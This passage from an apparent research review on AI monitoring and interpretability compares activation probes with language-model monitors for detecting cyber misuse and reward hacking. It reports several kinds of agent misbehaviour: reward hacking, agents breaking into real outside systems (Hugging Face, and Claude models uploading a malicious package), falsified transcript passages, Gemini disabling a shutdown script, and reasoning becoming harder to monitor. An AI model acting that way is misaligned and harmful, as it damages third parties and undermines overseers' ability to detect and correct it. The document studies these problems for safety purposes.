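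In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges and the system refused 0.05% of queries, or roughly one for every 110 forwarded. The table compares the system with three earlier designs. A serious weakness is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the testers' target questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
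|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the security gain is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the last design, and the expected number at the previous design's rate would be fewer than two. The last design also refuses about 140 more queries per million than the previous one.

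### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, had more trouble with changes in the input. They trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on very long prompts took a lot of computation, so they trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and long ones.

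A standard linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose harmless tokens score −1 and harmful ones 3, and a prompt of 100,000 tokens contains 100 consecutive harmful ones. The average is −0.996, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Researchers addressed this by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest result, which in this example is 3. But taking the maximum over a long prompt makes it more likely that a stray high score will cause a false alarm. One probe that took maximums wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

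The table compares the probe they selected with two older kinds of probe and two language models that read the text.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
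| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe with averaging | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but their detailed results put Flash and Pro slightly ahead of it. The selected probe is still impressive at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It was the best of these five at catching long attacks but clearly worse than either language model at catching attacks spread over several turns, so a developer can't judge a probe from a single test set.

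Combining the two methods worked best here too. The probe classified the clear cases, and a language model handled the uncertain ones. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than either method alone, and some settings beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error ranges overlapped, so the saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini.

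### A comparison on long agent sessions

Agents that use tools are harder to monitor, because a session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens with only a few harmful steps. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for such sessions at Reflection AI. The probe is a small nonlinear recurrent network with about 350,000 weights that updates a running memory at each token. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled passages.

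A probe reading activations and Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, were each set to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%, reversing the usual finding that language models are more accurate. However, the probe had learned from labels produced by a slower language-model procedure that checked each passage several times, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per passage. The result therefore shows that a specialised probe can outperform a general-purpose reader, but not that activations contain more information than text.

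The language models also raised fewer false alarms on other data. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. On single requests about hacking, at a stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 57.6%, but the probe also wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones, compared with 0.13% for Kimi K3. Both results favour using the probe as a first stage.

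Running a probe also takes more resources than its arithmetic alone suggests. When Reflection AI's probe shared the four chips that ran the model, output fell by 4.8% with 64 users, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth chip just for the probe cut the loss of output to 0.6%. Matching activations to users also takes engineering because, as *Undercurrent* (2026) explains, serving software processes pieces of many requests together and rearranges them at every step. The paper introduces a library that tracks which activations belong to which request.

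### Monitoring for reward hacking

Monitors can also look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as reward hacking. This means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading models with published weights did this in 50–96% of their runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Its broad definition included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after an instruction to solve the problem independently.

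Goodfire's researchers found a direction in the activations that accompanies reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple artificial coding examples. They then searched ordinary web text for passages that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to be very fast in speed tests but not in ordinary use, and another was about an AI system that hid information to cheat at a task. The direction therefore seems to represent something more general than a quirk of the coding examples.

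Probes built on this signal caught some cases that language models reading the chain of thought had missed, and they worked well beyond their training data. Developers could use them during training to decide when to pause a run or repair a faulty task before the model learns more from it. The web passages don't fully support the title's claim that models "know" they are cheating. They show that the direction responds to the topic of gaming a measure, which a model might also represent when it reads about cheating or decides against it.

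These are simple probes, and Goodfire didn't need to explain how a model comes to cheat. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* comes closer to a mechanistic tool, since it trains SAEs and fits linear classifiers to their latents. It reports that the resulting patterns reliably separate reward hacking from normal behaviour across several model families. Earlier comparisons give good reason to test such a method against a probe on the raw activations before committing to the SAE.

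### What the chain of thought offers

A language model that reads another model's chain of thought has some advantages over a probe. It needs no labelled examples, because developers can describe in words what it should look for, and it can quote the passage it flagged. Written reasoning can also reveal intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test, where its actions alone might look like honest mistakes.

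OpenAI uses a language model to monitor all of Astra's tool use, both inside the company and for customers. The monitor has access to Astra's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI considers this monitoring worth the significant computing power it requires.

An incident in July 2026 seems to support chain-of-thought monitoring. AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier. The monitor was not running at the time. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it made this judgement, so the judgement may be somewhat optimistic.

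Simpler methods sometimes analyze reasoning better than language models do. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared language models with probes and with simple text classifiers based on word frequency. When the simpler methods had training examples for the task, they did better on six of nine tasks.

A model's written reasoning can also lag behind its computation. In one example from Goodfire, a probe could detect the correct answer to a history question before the prompt had ended, but the model then wrote that it needed to recall the answer. A monitor that looks for plans in this reasoning could similarly miss one that the model settled on before writing anything.

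### Evidence that written reasoning is becoming less informative

OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour from its chain of thought. When Astra misbehaves, its reasoning contains less evidence of it than the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI cites results from British government testers which suggest that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

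Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than Sol, scoring 60.9% to Sol's 16.1% according to Forkast. Better control makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. The problem extends to monitors that also see actions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for most output lengths.

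OpenAI also finds that Astra behaves better than Sol. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra could have fewer flags just because it is less monitorable and the monitor misses more. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a serious flag means something like deleting a user's data without permission, and OpenAI expects the most destructive actions to be visible even without the model's reasoning. The comparison is weaker evidence about subtler misbehaviour.

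Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Alfano and colleagues note that this can happen when developers optimise a model against a monitor that reads its chain of thought. If a training run penalised a model for every shortcut it discussed in its reasoning, for example, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but still take them. Someone who only read the reasoning would then think the model had improved.

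Developers can avoid this problem by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Astra's case is harder to explain, because OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on the model. OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control over its reasoning grew, though it grew along with the ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models "beyond examining the model’s chain of thought", and the company is investigating activation monitoring among other alternatives. A probe doesn't depend on what a model writes, but it needs examples of the behaviour it should detect.

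### The Hugging Face inquiry

A monitor has to detect problems quickly. People investigating an incident have more time and usually want to know why it happened, which mechanistic tools ought to help explain.

According to Henry, staff from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from a message board the agents had used. This was enough for a detailed account. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

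The inquiry used no readings of the model's internals, as far as the published reports show. Henry searched METR's 91 pages and found no mention of activations or interpretability. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. They therefore had no independent check on what the agents had written about their motives. This matters because METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

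### What internal readings added at Anthropic

Anthropic used a wider range of methods to investigate its own incidents, in which four Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

Anthropic searched for more cases using the same two-stage design as its monitors, with a first stage that takes little compute and a second that takes more. A simple scan first checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

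Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), relied on a review of transcripts. It treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

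Most of the evidence for the change came from behavioural experiments. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly reasoned that the systems were real for only 1% of its actions.

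The investigators also edited what the model had seen and restarted it from points in the transcript. At one of these points, when they strengthened the evidence that the network was real, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued outside its intended environment about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

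The investigators then looked in the activations for doubts that the model had not written down. They applied an NLA to 234 actions for which the model had called the environment simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real. The investigators also used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. They found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

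Anthropic says these results are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest that the model's statements differed from its internal state. That caution seems right, because NLAs can invent details. The network was also real, so a description might reflect evidence the model had just read without showing that the model believed it. The 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate of such descriptions in a run that was simulated.

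For a second model, an unreleased one used for research, the NLA's output suggested at one point that the model was finding reasons to continue after establishing that its internet access was real. The internal readings otherwise revealed no hidden doubts, so they supported a conclusion that the behavioural experiments had already made likely. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

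Anthropic also tested which monitors would have caught three of the incidents. One monitor was a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, including the written reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped in the research model's case, because the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed and described the harm it had caused.

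Classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop people from misusing Claude for cyberattacks did better. When the investigators ran the classifiers' probes on the models' actions alone, the probes flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts, many of them before the model had reached the internet. One flag is enough to end a session. But Anthropic doesn't run these classifiers during cybersecurity exercises, because they would also flag much of the hacking that the exercises require.

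## The argument for why it lags, premise by premise

Simpler methods have won most of the comparisons so far, from detecting harmful requests to finding hidden flaws. The following argument tries to explain why:

1. Near-complete understanding of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) is out of reach for now.
2. Partial understanding therefore has to prove its value task by task.
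3. When developers know what they are looking for, they can label examples of it, and simpler methods that learn from labels do better.
4. When they don't know, questioning the model is usually enough, as long as the model reveals its reasoning.
5. Mechanistic tools therefore add value only in the cases that remain.

Most of this argument appears in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 essay in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from complete reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of future AI systems and tries the simplest methods first. Some critics think the team gave up too early, and others had already called for the field to shrink.

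### Near-complete understanding is out of reach

Neel Nanda, who runs the team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, he now thinks this vision is probably dead. He sees no way to achieve it before competition pushes companies to deploy AI at or above human level. His team's essay lists obstacles such as self-repair and the persistent errors of SAEs. It adds that models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace frontier models.

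Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think the problem is more basic. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can use might have to fit into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which would mean compressing the model by a factor of more than a billion. If this were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. An explanation that kept only the main patterns would also leave out rare cases, where the risks often lie.

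The compression argument seems right about whole models, even the modular addition network, since the formula that explains that network also makes it unnecessary. But the argument doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour in a large model. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because even a good circuit leaves part of a behaviour unexplained, and that part may include the cases that worry safety researchers.

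Models may still be more legible than this premise assumes. Cammarata reports that most neurons have one recognisable job, though knowing each neuron's job doesn't explain how they work together. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) points to progress on circuits. The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. OpenAI's research on weight-sparse models, which Gao co-wrote, explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, using a slightly stricter test of faithfulness.

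The two results are hard to compare, as Gao acknowledges, because his team trained new models to have simple circuits instead of explaining an existing one. He wants to start with small models, making a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, to learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. But he writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, and that full understanding may turn out to be impossible.

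It is also unclear what full understanding would mean. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that no person could hold enough detail in mind to answer every question about a large model. Looking up the details for one question at a time doesn't solve this, because the person also has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. A more modest goal would be answers that are more reliable than today's, but the commenter sees little difference between that goal and the pragmatic programme.

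None of these researchers claims near-complete understanding of a frontier model today, so the premise seems safe for now.

### Partial understanding has to prove its value

Google DeepMind's team reached this view through its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but didn't know how low the error had to be or how much a small improvement mattered. The team learned far more from practical tests, such as detecting harmful intent.

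The team therefore recommends proxy tasks, which use today's models to measure progress towards a goal for future ones. For instance, suppressing evaluation awareness in a current model is a proxy for being able to test a much more capable one. Researchers can start by following their curiosity, but the team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

One reader of Google DeepMind's essay objects that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, and the reader doubts he would have done well to consider only plans that would work within ten years, roughly the team's own horizon. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes a related selection problem. If researchers judge every mechanistic project against black-box baselines, the projects that survive will be the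 ones that improved a score, whether or not they produced any understanding.

Famous discoveries are weak evidence, because people remember the curiosity-driven research that succeeded and forget the rest. The team's standard is also looser than its critics suggest, since a correct prediction can serve as a proxy task, and Newton's mechanics would have passed such a test. In interpretability, for example, the claim that a single direction controls refusal predicts that erasing the direction will make a model comply with harmful requests.

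The critics get better support from research that Google DeepMind's team admires. According to the team, the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads that group, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. If his group had insisted on a task from the start, it might have missed one of the field's best practical results. Google DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and, unlike most researchers, early access to new models, where almost any exploration may turn up something interesting.

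Tests on current models also can't show how long a method will keep working. Gao compares some pragmatic methods to fixing software by switching settings until the fault disappears. The fix may stop working because nobody knows why it worked. He expects an approach that people understand to last longer, or at least to give some warning before it fails. That is plausible, but there is little evidence so far that mechanistic explanations carry over between models. Even models trained on modular addition have learned different mechanisms under different training settings.

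### Labels favour simpler methods

This premise has the most evidence, including the comparison of SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets. Marks objected that detecting harmful intent was a poor test of SAEs, and the team now partly agrees. It calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, and recommends building a dataset once there is something definite to study. Tests with labelled targets therefore miss the main strength of SAEs. That is a good reason not to dismiss SAEs altogether, but it doesn't weaken the premise, which concerns only known targets.

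A more serious difficulty is that a method can score well on a known target without doing what the developer wanted. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda discusses an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. He thinks such edits may work by adding a very strong new record that drowns out the old one, rather than replacing it. The edited model gives train directions to Rome, as it would if the fact had been replaced, but it may also answer "Rome" if a user mentions loving the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born.

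He thinks unlearning has the same problem and should be called knowledge suppression. Anyone with full control of a model can undo the suppression fairly easily, which matters a great deal to a developer who plans to publish the weights. A test that only counts correct answers to biology questions would not show whether the knowledge is gone.

Knowing the mechanism can help remove knowledge from a model. Guo and colleagues found that edits aimed at the components that look up a fact were harder to undo by retraining than other edits. But the retraining test is behavioural, so a developer could run it without knowing the mechanism. The example therefore seems to be stronger evidence against relying on easy tests than against using simple methods.

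Labels can also be hard to get. To test a lie detector, researchers need natural examples of models lying, and Google DeepMind's team points out that researchers must first establish that the examples involve deception. If they can't, they have no reliable labels for training a probe, even though they know what they are looking for.

### Questioning the model is usually enough

Google DeepMind's own example concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes resisted being shut down. The researchers had the model solve a series of maths problems at a computer terminal. Partway through, a message warned that the machine would shut down if the model requested the next problem. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and it sometimes did, even when it was told to allow the shutdown.

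The researchers first read the model's chain of thought, in which it reasoned that it couldn't finish the problems if the machine shut down, or that the strange script might be the real puzzle. They then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. After that the model always complied, so confusion was a better explanation than a drive for self-preservation. The researchers ended the project without using white-box methods, which would have taken substantial resources to apply to such a large model.

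The researchers got a hypothesis from the written reasoning and tested it by editing the prompt, so they didn't have to trust the reasoning. Audits provide similar evidence. Black-box tools did best overall in AuditBench, and in Pando the models' own explanations were the most useful evidence when they were truthful.

The premise depends on models' reasoning remaining visible, and it is becoming less so. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less informative than its predecessor's. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic has found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning.

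That is one reason Lindsey gives for a change of strategy at Anthropic, which he described on 3 December 2026. The company's interpretability team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully, but over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise. Another reason is the growing number of incidents, including attacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

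Anthropic's team has thus moved in much the same direction as Google DeepMind's did a year earlier. Google DeepMind's team stressed its disappointment with ambitious research, while Lindsey stresses that safety work now needs interpretability, and both reasons could be correct.

If questioning models becomes less reliable, probes or natural language autoencoders may gain from it before mechanistic methods do. Natural language autoencoders helped agents in the auditing tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

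There is an argument that such tools will eventually hit a limit. A supporter of ambitious research, commenting on Gao's essay, warns that optimising a model against an internal signal rewards it for hiding that signal. Someone who understood the underlying mechanism might be able to correct the problem at its source, and the mechanism might be harder to disguise than the signal. This seems a reasonable case for long-term research, but nobody can yet compare the two approaches on a frontier model because the ambitious one isn't ready.

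### Can AI agents make the analysis cheap?

People need hours to understand a single circuit. If AI agents could do this work reliably, much of the case for trying simpler methods first would disappear.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested ten AI agents on an early step, finding the right latent. They used Gemma 2 9B and SAEs with 131,072 latents each. Each of the 20 tasks named a concept, such as Portuguese text, earnings reports or descriptions of medical symptoms. The agent wrote its own test passages, saw which latents fired on them, and submitted the one it thought represented the concept best. The researchers compared its choice with a reference latent selected by human experts, using three scores:

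- Rank measures how prominent the latent is when the concept is present. If *r* is a latent's average position among all latents, sorted by activation, the score is 100 × 2*r*(expert) / (*r*(agent) + *r*(expert)). If the expert's latent comes 10th and the agent's 30th, the score is 50.
- Selectivity is 100 × (2 × AUC − 1), where the AUC compares texts that express the concept with other texts. Some of the other texts are deliberately confusing, such as English passages about Portuguese.
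- Steering measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's answers when the researchers amplify the latent. They subtract the result for the unedited model or for a random direction, whichever is higher.

| Who chose the latents | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
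| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

The agents were almost as good as the experts at finding latents that respond to a concept, but the latents they chose were only about half as effective for steering. Tan and colleagues found that agents designed sensible experiments but often misread the measurements.

The steering gap probably exaggerates the difference between agents and people. The agents couldn't test steering before submitting an answer, and a latent's firing pattern is a poor guide to its effect on the output, while some of the experts' latents came from a public collection of latents for steering. The agents' scores also rose with their general ability (rank correlation 0.80), so newer models may well do better. GPT-6 Astra was not among the ten tested.

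Much work remains between finding a latent and explaining a behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) describes an agent that searches for circuits by removing unneeded connections from among tens of thousands. The agent doesn't interpret what each component computes. Other agents do write explanations, but it is hard to know whether to believe them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compares such explanations with those of human researchers on six published circuit-analysis tasks. The agents appeared to agree with the humans, but the paper found problems with the comparison, including the risk that the agents had remembered the answers.

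Mistakes also matter more when a single system does all the work. Barez and colleagues warn that an agent can repeat the same error across every feature it analyses, whereas human researchers are at least somewhat independent. They suggest that experts check a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%. For a dictionary with a million latents, that is 50,000 explanations, which would take more than 800 hours to check at one minute each, so people could remain the bottleneck.

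Transluce, the laboratory that produced automated neuron descriptions, plans to avoid written explanations. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training one model to predict the results of experiments on another. For example, a developer might ask which tasks a model deliberately underperforms on. The system would turn this question into a short program that gives the model the same tasks with and without a label marking them as a safety test, scores the answers and reports any large drop. Running the program shows how the model behaves, so the training data can't contain wrong answers.

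The program could still test the wrong thing, for instance if an AI judge scored the answers badly. The experiments may include steering and activation patching, but the trained model would be another large network that nobody understands. If the plan works, developers will get answers about a model's behaviour without anyone explaining its mechanism.

Agents also reduce the work needed for simpler methods, such as the prompt editing that Karvonen and colleagues used. So automation will probably make mechanistic analysis much more common, but may not make it a better choice than the alternatives.

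### The cases that remain, including science

If all four premises hold, mechanistic tools are most useful for behaviour that nobody has labelled and that the model doesn't reveal when questioned. Such behaviour could be a small part of everyday work but include the most dangerous cases, such as a model that hides its aims well. However, the results on AuditBench's best-concealed behaviours give little sign that the tools work on those cases yet.

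Scientific discovery could make the remaining area much larger. Amodei noted in 2025 that AI had become better at predicting DNA and protein sequence data, but that people often couldn't understand the patterns it used. He wrote that recent research had made it clear that interpretability can help. Researchers can't question a network trained on DNA about its reasoning, because it outputs predictions about DNA rather than English. Labels don't solve the problem either, because a classifier trained on samples from sick and healthy people might detect a disease accurately without revealing which pattern it relies on.

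In this setting, partial understanding can be valuable in itself. If researchers found one previously unknown marker of a disease inside a network, doctors might be able to test for it without using the network. To be strong evidence for mechanistic tools, the marker should also indicate the disease in patients whose data were not used to find it. Researchers should also check whether a standard statistical analysis of the same data would have found it. If so, the marker would be just as useful to doctors but would be little evidence that mechanistic tools are needed.

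### Agreement on the facts and disagreement on funding

| Position | Full understanding of frontier models | What to fund |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Far out of reach, though not ruled out | Mostly practical work, with ambitious research as one bet among several |
| Gao | Not achieved, and perhaps impossible | Rigorous work on small models, building up to larger ones |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Probably unattainable | Less mechanistic work and more study of large-scale patterns |
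| Lindsey | Anthropic's main long-term aim until recently | Safety work that could pay off within 18 months, plus basic science |
| Barez and colleagues | Far from achieved | No fixed division |

Gao and Google DeepMind's team agree on most of the facts. Both think that current tools give only partial understanding and that researchers need measurable tests. They disagree about which tests to use and what to work on next. Gao wants stricter measures of how completely an explanation accounts for a network. Google DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious work, like all other work, by its results on practical tasks. The reader who doubted that full understanding is possible still likes most of the ambitious research and thinks the two sides may hardly disagree about what to do.

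Much of the remaining disagreement is about time. The supporter who warned about hidden signals would call a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Google DeepMind's team gives special weight to the possibility that AI will match human abilities within two to five years, which makes a programme that might take ten years look much less attractive.

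Hendrycks and Hiscott dispute some of the facts. They describe the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research as roughly nonexistent, whereas Google DeepMind's team lists real but partial successes, such as finding evidence that models plan ahead. Some of the dispute is about definitions. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, a method of looking for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and using those patterns to control a model. The vector that changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in tests fits that description, so they could count it as a success for their approach. Their list of failures also includes saliency maps, an input attribution method that isn't mechanistic in the narrow sense.

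Barez and colleagues compare six research programmes and don't rank any of them first. They rate the pragmatic approach high for use on large models and medium for resistance to deception. They rate the ambitious approach low for use on large models but high for resistance to deception. These ratings are judgements, and the ambitious approach's high rating describes what it might achieve, since nobody has completed this research for a large model. They regard how to divide resources among the six as an open, non-technical question.

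OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.
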